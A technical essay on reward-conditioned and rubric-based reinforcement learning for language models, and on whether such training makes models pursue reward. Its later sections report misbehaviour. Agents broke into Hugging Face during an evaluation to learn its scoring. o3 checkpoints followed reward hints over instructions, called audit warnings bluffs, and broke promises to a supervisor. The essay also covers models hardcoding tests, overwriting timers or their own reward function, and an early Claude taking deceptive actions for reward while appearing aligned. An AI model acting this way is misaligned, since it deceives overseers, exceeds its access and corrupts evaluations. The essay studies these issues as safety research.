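Schmidhuber suggested asking an agent for as much as twice the highest reward it had achieved, in the hope that it would generalise. Later experiments give little support for this. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance follows the requested reward up to about the highest value in the data and drops sharply beyond it. The training objective does not determine what a reward label means if no training example has that label. The same difficulty arises when a language model has never solved a hard problem, since every example for that problem is labelled "score: 0".

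Reward-conditioned training also has difficulty with reward scores that are rare in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where the right first move stands out only among runs with very high total reward. Such a run appears in the data with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$ for a task of $H$ steps, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Unlike methods that learn the value of individual moves, reward-conditioned training cannot in general combine good parts of different runs.

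Luck causes a different failure, which more data does not fix. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only gambles earn 1, so a model asked for 1 gambles every time and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 solves this case. But *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time and −2.5 on average. If the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 are gambles. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. A model trained with REINFORCE would learn to avoid the gamble, because REINFORCE also includes the losing runs in its average.

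To correct for luck, Paster and colleagues group runs by what the agent did, leaving out what chance contributed, and label each run with its group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, this raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Luck matters little when an exact checker scores a language model's answers, because the same answer always earns the same score. It matters more when the judge is noisy, or when an agent deals with people and tools that respond unpredictably.

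### Reward labels combined with GRPO

A prompt can also include a reward label while the reward still weights the gradient update. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *RC-GRPO* for agents that complete tasks through a series of tool calls, such as moving and searching files. They were concerned that a model fine-tuned on perfect demonstrations produces nearly identical attempts, so that all the attempts in a GRPO group get the same reward and give no update.

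The first stage is ordinary reward-conditioned training on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, labelled high or low. In the second stage, GRPO samples five attempts per task, each with a randomly chosen high or low label. The checker then gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, regardless of its label, and the normalised rewards weight the gradients as usual. The gradient claim holds only in the second stage, where the label is just a request chosen before the attempt began.

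The table gives success rates on 80 held-out tasks, with the high label supplied where the model had trained with labels.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO with labels | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with labels | 85.00% | 48.75% |

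Most of the gain comes from the first stage. With labels added to GRPO, Qwen then solved nine more tasks and Llama two more. Even the gain for Qwen is uncertain, because the paper lists batch sizes of 256 for GRPO with labels and 64 for GRPO without them. The first stage also ran for five passes over its data, compared with two for the version trained only on successes.

Zhong and colleagues explain the second-stage gain by the varied rewards that the labels guarantee within a group, but varied rewards alone are not enough. Suppose three attempts with the high label all succeed and two with the low label both fail. The successes each get a weight of +0.82 and the failures −1.22. But if every attempt with the high label succeeds, each gets the same weight whatever it contains, and by the baseline argument their average contribution is zero. The model can learn to act better under a label only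 from differences between attempts with that label.

Their measurements do not settle the matter either. The reported average gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group is 3.58 with labels and 3.46 without. With five attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, that gap cannot exceed 2.5, so these figures must cover more than one group. Training may also weaken the labels' effect, because GRPO reinforces success under the low label too. The KL penalty slows this by keeping the model close to its first-stage behaviour.

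### Scores that arrive during an episode

A model can also read rewards that it has really earned. Suppose it answers the multiplication question, reads its score $R_1$, and answers again. If the trainer rewards only the second answer, the update is

$$(R_2 - b)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1, R_1)\big]$$

The first score, $R_1$, is part of the text the model reads, and the second score weights the parameter update. The trainer masks the tokens of $R_1$, like those of any tool result, because the checker produced them. A faulty checker can now affect the model's answer immediately, because the model may change a correct first answer of 408 if the checker returns 0 for it. An error in the second score still affects only the parameter update.

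The update gives the first answer the same weight as the second. If the model writes 398, reads a score of 0 and then writes 408, the update reinforces 398 as well. This is useful when a wrong attempt reveals something the model needs, but the model gets no extra reward for being right the first time unless the reward is the sum of both scores.

Test results from tools work the same way. A programming agent might run its code, read that four of five tests pass, and fix the fifth before it submits. If the final checker uses the same tests, their results can reveal the reward before the checker assigns it. In other tasks, the feedback doesn't predict the final reward well. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to move a report and delete a log file, does both, and then creates the log file again. Every command may have run without an error, but the reward is 0 because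 the final state of the files is wrong.

### Learning to learn from rewards

If the task changes from one episode to the next, training can teach a model to use the rewards it reads. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. Suppose a model chooses between two levers ten times per episode. One lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and which is which is set at random for each episode. A policy that cannot see its rewards averages a total of 5 per episode, whatever it does. A policy that sees them can guess once, then stay after a 1 or switch after a 0, and average 9.5.

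REINFORCE can teach this rule without a term for it in the loss. Among episodes that begin with a 0, the model gets more reward in those where it then switches levers, so REINFORCE weights switching after a 0 more heavily. The trained model will find the rewarded lever in a new episode even with its parameters frozen. A policy that had only learned to pull the left lever would need further updates if the reward moved to the right one.

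In this training, rewards serve both as weights on the model's choices and as text in its input. In a sequence of ten choices, the reward for the third counts toward the weights on the first three and appears in the input for the remaining seven. Rewards received before a choice can be left out of its weight, because the choice cannot change them and they act only as a baseline.

A model that can read its rewards can also search in a way that the parameter update does not allow. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO failed to store the two-digit secrets, but a model that could read its earlier guesses and their scores could rule out each wrong code and find the secret after about 50 guesses on average. Training on many different secrets could store this search method in the parameters, though the code found in each episode would be lost when the episode's text was cleared.

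## Rubrics and grading criteria in the prompt

A rubric describes how a judge will score any answer to a question, whereas a reward is the score for one particular answer. A model can therefore read a rubric in its prompt before writing anything. Suppose the prompt for "What is 17 × 24?" adds that a correct product earns 0.6, clear working 0.3 and tidy notation 0.1. The reward is still not in the model's input, because it doesn't exist yet. But the model can now estimate what a draft would earn, so saying that the model "never sees the reward" would be misleading.

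Putting the rubric in the prompt changes only the context in which the trainer computes each gradient, and the score still reaches the parameters as a weight. But the one-bit limit on what an update can reveal about the reward function no longer applies, because it relies on the sampled text being independent of that function, and text sampled with the rubric in the prompt depends on it.

A model can also obtain grading information that isn't in its prompt. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

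### Hidden rubrics

In most rubric-based training, only the judge reads the rubric. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, built about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes 32 answers to each question, given only the question itself. The judge reads each answer alongside the rubric and the source passage, and its scores add up to one reward between 0 and 1.

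The trained model received 71.7% of the available reward on new questions and also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents. Because the model never reads the passages, training can reinforce a fact only if the model already produces it sometimes. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore expect habits such as precision, rather than facts, to transfer.

A rubric gives partial credit, so its score can carry more information than a pass or fail. If each criterion in the multiplication rubric is either met or missed, eight different totals are possible, so the reward carries up to three bits. But the update applies the same total to every token in the answer. Suppose one answer reaches 408 with muddled working and untidy notation, earning 0.6, and another reaches 398 with clear working and tidy notation, earning 0.4. If the baseline is 0.5, the second answer falls below it,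 and the update makes the clear working less likely.

Such conflicts are common. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer's advantage into one part per criterion. In 54.6% of the sampled answers in medicine and 50.4% in science, at least one part had the opposite sign to the total.

### Comparing answers with and without the rubric

A model trained with hidden rubrics may learn to write as if it had read them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each subject. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, provided a reference score.

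At each checkpoint, the team put the rubric $C$ in the prompt for 300 test questions and sampled 10 answers to each. The same policy then computed the log-probability of every answer twice, with and without the rubric in its context. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\Big], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

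A gap of −0.1 means that a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it gives with the rubric in the prompt.

The gap closely followed the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had stopped improving, while the gap levelled off or widened again. The policy was therefore learning to raise the judge's reward in ways that reading the rubric would not have produced.

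The gap could also shrink if the model stopped responding to rubrics. To check for this in the weak-judge runs, the team graded the answers written with the rubric in the prompt. The average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 and 0.65 with the rubric, more than any trained checkpoint scored without it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that adding the rubric raised the scores of four untrained models by 31 to 46 percentage points.

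These large gains do not show that a model tries harder when it knows how a judge will grade it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or disclaimer. Such a rubric is close to a list of what to write. A useful control would present the same list as a reader's request, without mentioning grading.

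For the same reason, a small gap shows only that the policy has adopted the behaviour a rubric elicits, including any faults. After medical training with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. But judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, mainly because the trained model's answers were longer and less accurate.

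### Training with the rubric in view

A model trained with a rubric in its prompt could learn to follow whatever criteria the prompt contains, or it could acquire the particular behaviours that rubric rewards. Both earn the same reward while the rubric stays the same. If the trainer removes or changes the rubric, a model that has learned only to follow criteria should change its behaviour, while one that has acquired the rewarded behaviours should keep them.

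If every training prompt contains the same criteria, the model behaves much the same after they are removed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models on logic puzzles with the scoring rules in the prompt, such as 2 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63% of the puzzles when tested without the rules, compared with 51% for one trained without them. Including the rules at test time raised its accuracy only slightly.

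The team also trained a model with the scores in the prompt reversed, while the actual reward stayed the same. The reversed scores misled the model at first, but it later outperformed the model trained without any rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned either to ignore the stated scores or to read them backwards. Testing it with the correct rules could distinguish these explanations, because a model that reads scores backwards should then do worse. Either way, the actual rewards, which weighted the updates, overrode the scores in the prompt. Part of the benefit of including rules must come from something other than describing the reward accurately, perhaps the extra detail about the task.

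Results are worse when each question has its own rubric and the rubric stays in the prompt throughout training. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics for grading the replies. The paper's own method, RuscaRL, shows the model the criteria only early in training. In a group of eight answers, the model generates the first with all the criteria in the prompt, the last with none, and the others with intermediate shares. About a fifth of the way through training, these shares drop quickly to zero.

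| Rubric during training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| Hidden | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Visible throughout | 36.8 | 21.7 |
| Visible, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 46.3 |

In RuscaRL, the model writes an answer with the criteria in its prompt, but the trainer computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability without them. The update therefore trains the model to give that answer when it sees only the question. When the trainer kept the criteria in the prompt for the update too, the HealthBench score was 45.7 instead of 56.4. Reinforcing answers with the criteria present evidently carried over only partly to prompts without them.

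Removing the rubric before the update also lets reinforcement learning more often reinforce tokens that the policy rarely samples from the plain prompt. Suppose the policy samples token D 5% of the time from the plain prompt but 50% of the time with the rubric. RuscaRL can then reward D ten times as often as ordinary REINFORCE. The standard correction for samples from a different distribution would multiply each of these gradients by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and cancel this advantage on average. When Zhou and colleagues tried the correction, the score fell to 44.8. They attribute the drop to the noise the correction adds, but the correction also removes the benefit of showing the rubric.

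Later studies cast doubt on RuscaRL's advantage over hidden rubrics. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RuscaRL to two Qwen3 models and saw the reward collapse when the criteria disappeared from the prompt. A sudden drop is expected, because visible criteria raise even an untrained model's score, but the final results were poor too. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 when trained with hidden rubrics. Zhu and colleagues also found RuscaRL worse, averaging 56.9 over seven benchmarks against 60.3 for hidden rubrics.

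RISE-RL keeps ordinary and guided answers apart. GRPO trains on answers to the plain prompt, as usual. The model also writes a second set of answers after reading up to five important criteria that its ordinary answers often miss. If a guided answer scores above the average ordinary answer on the full rubric, the trainer raises its probability under the plain prompt. The weight on each token includes the factor

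$$\frac{0.1}{p+0.1}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability without the criteria. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a factor of 0.67, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1, so the update concentrates on what the model would not have written unprompted.

In one medical example, all eight of the original model's answers omitted a required disclaimer and advice to see an obstetrician before travelling. After 300 steps with RISE-RL, none of eight answers missed this requirement, whereas five of eight still missed it after training with a hidden rubric.

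Withdrawing the guidance still helped on HealthBench, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.9 without guidance, 59.4 when guidance ended after 60 steps, and 56.0 when it continued throughout. Over three medical benchmarks, however, continuous guidance did slightly better than none (71.1 against 70.9), so it did not lower scores everywhere.

### Self-distillation from rubrics and feedback

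Another way to use a rubric is to train the model to imitate its own predictions with the rubric in view. In this self-distillation, the "student" is the policy with the plain prompt, and the "teacher" is the same model with extra text in its context. The student writes an answer. The teacher then processes that answer and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, training minimises

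$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Matching them can raise the probability of a token the student did not sample, and the signal varies by position.

Rezaei and colleagues describe two earlier forms of the method. In the first, Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher a reference answer. In the second, Hübotter and colleagues gave it feedback on the student's attempt, such as failed tests, runtime errors or a judge's critique. Failed tests can reveal the attempt's reward. When they do, the reward changes the parameters through the teacher's predictions, and the gradient claim fails.

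A rubric describes how a judge awards scores but doesn't give the score of a particular answer. If the only training signal comes from a teacher model with the rubric in its prompt, there is no reward, so the claim about how reward enters the gradient doesn't apply. Training still puts information about the grading into the student's parameters. If the trainer used only the sampled token at each position, the update would again be a weighted log-probability gradient. The weight would be the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's, so it would depend on the rubric without the answer being scored.

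Rezaei and colleagues trained four Qwen models this way with a frozen teacher and no judge. The models gained an average of 6.1 points on medical benchmarks and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. GRPO needed about a million calls to a judge for the medical training alone. That judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. With a stronger judge, GRPO sometimes did better than self-distillation.

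For the two reasoning models, the team applied the loss only to the final answer. The teacher's reasoning sometimes referred to the criteria, and a student trained on it would have learned to refer to a rubric that was not in its prompt. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result. Self-distillation alone lowered their 8-billion-parameter model's score on a medical test from 54.2 to 44.7. Adding it to ordinary rubric-based training reduced the average over seven benchmarks from 60.3 to 56.7. They prove that a small step towards a better teacher can reduce the student's expected reward. The four-token example shows how, if B and D are right and A and C are wrong:

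| Token | Student | Teacher | Student halfway to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| B (right) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| C (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| D (right) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Expected reward | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The teacher is right more often because it strongly favours D, but it also avoids B, which the student relies on. When the student's logits are halfway to the teacher's, it has lost more reward from B than it has gained from D. If it matched the teacher exactly, its reward would rise to 0.42, so the proof does not explain a lasting decline when the teacher is fixed. But in Zhu and colleagues' formula, the teacher is the current policy with the rubric added, so its targets change as the student does. Rezaei and colleagues froze the teacher, capped the loss at each token, and reported each run's best checkpoint, any of which may explain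 their better results.

CoCA, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, uses the rubric to decide where credit goes but not whether it is positive or negative. A judge scores each criterion, and comparison with the other answers in the group gives each criterion $j$ an advantage $A_j$. The model then reads the answer with and without that criterion in its context. Tokens whose predicted distributions change most get a larger share, $\omega_{j,t}$, which averages 1 over the answer. With $A$ for the answer's total advantage, each token's advantage is

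$$\hat A_t = A + \sum_j A_j(\omega_{j,t} - 1)$$

where the sum usually covers only the two criteria with the largest advantages. The wrong answer of 398 had a total advantage of −0.1, made up of −0.3 for the product, +0.15 for the working and +0.05 for the notation. If the token "398" has shares of 3 for the product and 0.5 for the working, its advantage becomes −0.78. A token in the working with shares of 0.5 and 1.5 gets +0.13. The update now discourages the wrong number and encourages the clear working.

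CoCA raised the seven-benchmark average to 64.5. Shuffling the shares of credit among each answer's tokens lowered it to 53.1, below the untrained model's 55.3, so the gain depends on directing credit to the right tokens. CoCA still uses the reward only as a weight on sampled tokens, so the gradient claim holds, although the model's own reading of the rubric helps set that weight.

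## Whether a model trained this way can still aim at reward

The standard update uses the reward only as a weight, which does not settle what the trained model will try to do. Turner's 2022 essay, which helped spread the saying about reward, argues from the update mechanism that reward will not become a trained agent's main goal. It covers policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

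### Turner's argument

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The argument has five steps, and only the first two use the mathematics of the update.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. | Mathematics for actions, interpretation for "thoughts" |
| 2. Reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward. | Mathematics, nearly |
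| 3. Early in training, the robot thinks about rubbish and not about reward. | Prediction |
| 4. Once it understands the button, it already cares about rubbish and declines to seize the button. | Prediction |
| 5. Reward does not become its main goal. | Follows only if steps 3 and 4 hold |

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he revised this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The derivation supports the revised wording. Several internal computations can lead to the same token, and the gradient changes every parameter that affects the token's probability, regardless of which computation produced it.

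The second step is nearly right because the update directly reinforces only what the policy samples. A thought that the policy never samples can become more likely only as a side effect of other changes, for example through shared parameters.

Turner defends the third step by asking why a robot in a blue room would think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it" any more than "if putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall, do it". This argument is reasonable for a network that starts from random parameters, but it fails for a language model, which has already learned about rewards and graders from text when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded this point and now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

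The fourth step compares the robot to a person who refuses a drug because taking it would replace the things they care about now. The comparison requires an agent that has stable goals, understands its own training and protects those goals from change. None of these traits comes from the update rule. A model that had already come to value reward could protect that goal by the same reasoning. The step also addresses only seizing the button, not seeking reward by doing tasks in whatever way scores best.

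Textbook theorems prove that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these theorems assume more thorough exploration than any real agent achieves, and that if they applied to people, everyone would end up crossing the world for the most rewarding drug. The objection is sound, since a language model samples only a tiny fraction of its possible answers. But it shows only that training need not find the highest-reward policy. It doesn't settle what the policy that training does find aims at.

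### What the mathematics entails

As noted earlier, the standard algorithms make the same update under any two reward functions that agree on the sampled answers. The same holds for a whole training run. Two runs with the same starting parameters and random draws stay identical, because each identical update leads to an identical next batch:

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)\ \text{for every sampled } \tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_k = \theta'_k\ \text{for every step } k$$

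Here $\tau$ is a trajectory. The result holds even if a value head shares parameters with the policy, because the head also learns from the reward numbers.

In CoinRun, $R$ could be a reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at that end, both functions produce the same agent. The designers meant to reward the coin, but their intention had no effect on the parameters.

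A third function, "whatever number the trainer's computer has stored as the reward", also agrees with the first two as long as the agent never alters that number. The rewards therefore don't determine whether the agent's goal is the coin, the wall or the number. Reward is not the goal by definition, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out either. The goal depends on other factors, such as the initial parameters and which behaviours the network learns most easily.

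Designers can separate the coin from the wall by moving the coin in some training levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains why this may not work against a model that pursues reward itself. If such a model correctly anticipates the grader, it will produce whatever behaviour the designers reward, so training it in more situations won't penalise its pursuit of reward.

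Policy-gradient training can also reinforce text about the grader. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at programming tasks open with text about what the tests will check. The model passes 60% of those attempts and 50% of the rest, so its average reward is 0.505. Openings about the tests have an expected advantage of +0.095, and other openings have −0.005. If we treat the opening as a choice between two options, an average step of size $\eta$ raises the first logit by $0.00475\eta$ and lowers the second by the same amount. The calculation would be the same for any other opening with the same frequency and pass rate.

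OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes such a change during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were graded or monitored, on both capability and alignment tests. In one alignment test, this reasoning became steadily more common while the total length of reasoning stayed about the same. Successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so rewards for cheating are unlikely to explain the trend.

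A rising trend does not prove that thinking about the grader earned more reward. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less training reward.

### Selection for policies that act as if they sought reward

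Ringer's comparison of training to selective breeding suggests an objection to Turner's thesis. If training selects for high reward, it should favour models that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly pursue fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the right-hand wall.

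This answers the simple version of the objection, but some of the things that accompany reward are easier to reinforce than others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a goal that works in every context might be reinforced in every context. For example, working out what the grader will reward can help in thousands of kinds of task, while putting rubbish away earns reward in only one.

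Grading mistakes add to this pressure. If a checker wrongly rejects correct answers to 2% of problems, a model that always answers correctly earns an average reward of 0.98, while one that gives whatever the checker accepts earns 1. The update favours the second behaviour if the policy ever samples the answers that the checker accepts on those problems.

A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case, a model that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. Under Turner's definition, an agent can be a reward optimiser without representing reward, as long as it takes the higher-reward action when reward and task conflict. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more narrowly, requiring a model to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Because selection acts on behaviour, it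 can favour a model that meets Turner's definition but not Højmark's.

### Algorithms outside the thesis, and algorithms learned inside it

In comments on LessWrong, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, adds that people make important decisions by predicting outcomes. He expects agents that predict future reward well to optimise for it. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with a high predicted chance of winning.

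Turner limited the thesis to policy-gradient methods, so these examples do not refute it. That class is still important because it includes PPO, GRPO and most of their variants. But the examples do show that the thesis does not extend to every system built around a language model. If a program samples 100 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, the whole system optimises for that score even if the language model does not.

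Gwern's other objection applies within the class. A simple training algorithm can produce a network that runs a different learning algorithm, such as the network that reads its rewards in the two-lever game described earlier. REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the network it trains acts as if it had one. Gwern compares this to evolution, which does not plan but produced people who can plan how to win at Go.

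The objection is logically correct that the way an update uses reward does not determine how the resulting network uses it. But the ambiguity in CoinRun also arises here, because the network responds to a printed score that, in training, always matched the number that weighted the update. If a tester printed 1 for a lever that earned nothing, the network would presumably keep pulling it. The objection also applies only if the model can read some feedback, such as test results.

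### Turner's reply on reward hacking

By 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in their tests, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Some readers took this as proof that the models were aiming at reward. Turner replied that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for example by hardcoding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase its reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner's thesis was about reward optimisation, but nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming.

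As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude by gradual steps into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Tampering was far from the default, but reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour more common. At the same rate, a run of 5.3 million answers, the size of R1-Zero's, would include about 1,300 attempts. If these raised the reward used in the update, training would reinforce them.

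Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce reward optimisation spontaneously. For Turner, the evidence against this prediction would be a model that chooses reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, without having been instructed or fine-tuned to maximise reward, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

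One commenter agreed that current models would probably not short-circuit their reward, but thought that models like o3 "want" to solve the task in a sense closer to what is rewarded than to what people intend, so tampering with the test code can count as solving it. Another commenter saw little practical difference between this and short-circuiting the reward, except in the unusual case that a model can overwrite the reward value directly. A third replied that securing the reward function would be much more important if a model were truly optimising for reward.

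Turner's distinction is clear for a number in the trainer's memory but less clear for the instruments that produce it. Commenters discussed a model that was told to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer. One thought this looked like hacking the reward, while another regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera.

### A toy environment for reasoning about reward

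*Metagaming Matters* found that o3's reasoning about its tests was often too convoluted to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) therefore reduces the conflict between instructions and reward to choosing a number. The prompt gives a direct instruction, and a separate field contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint instead of the instruction. The post compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training with the released model.

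The late checkpoint consistently gamed more than the other two across different wordings of the instruction. It followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when the name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was probably not following hints just because they were conspicuous. It also decoded and followed a hint written in an esoteric programming language that is very hard to read.

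Even with stronger warnings, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It did so whether it was told in the prompt that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, that an audit was almost certain, or that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar case from the same training. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

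These choices resemble the first part of Turner's test, since the model gave up the requested task for a promised reward. But no real reward was at stake, and the model did not interfere with any scoring process. It might also have treated the hint as evidence of what the task's author really wanted, though the explicit warnings make this less plausible.

Commenters on the toy environment debate what kind of goal could explain the model's behaviour. One argues that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would reveal itself so readily, because a model with a secret long-term goal would avoid the risk. One of the post's authors replies that the model may not expect this behaviour to lead to retraining that would threaten a long-term goal. The author concludes that current methods cannot tell these two kinds of model apart. This is the safer reading, since the behaviour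 is the same in both cases.

### Evidence that would separate the two

If a model pursues reward, it should change its behaviour to match when it learns that the grader's preferences have changed, whereas a model that pursues what was rewarded should continue as before. Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing what models believe about a grader's preferences. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that describe those preferences but never show a model acting on them.

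A new belief about the grader can also change what a model thinks its users want. The team therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, then reversed them in a second copy of the model. In one copy, for example, the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways to write a loop and users prefer the other. Comparing the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

Across four checkpoints of o3's capability training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among the other parties changed much less. A second experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task, because the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

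| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain this.

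This is the best evidence here that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model aim at what it believes earns reward. It comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning might have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. It also doesn't meet Turner's test, because the models tried to satisfy the grader rather than alter its output.

Training a model on rewarded cheating can produce a clearer case of aiming at reward. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who worked on the o3 studies, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model took actions that it believed would earn high reward in the current episode, even when they were harmful or deceptive. It appeared aligned when no reward or grading was salient. The experiment shows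 that a model can aim at reward, but its unusual training data make it weak evidence about ordinary training runs.

Turner suggests testing whether reinforcement learning alone can create the goal by repeating any positive result on a model whose pretraining data contain nothing about AI. If that model also pursued its reward signal, it could not have learned to do so from stories about AI.

It is harder to tell whether a model seeks reward as a final goal or as a means to something else. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum. A model with a longer-term goal should hold back, because the developers might not deploy it if it misbehaves. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and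 the late o3 checkpoint dismissed a plain statement about human review as a bluff.
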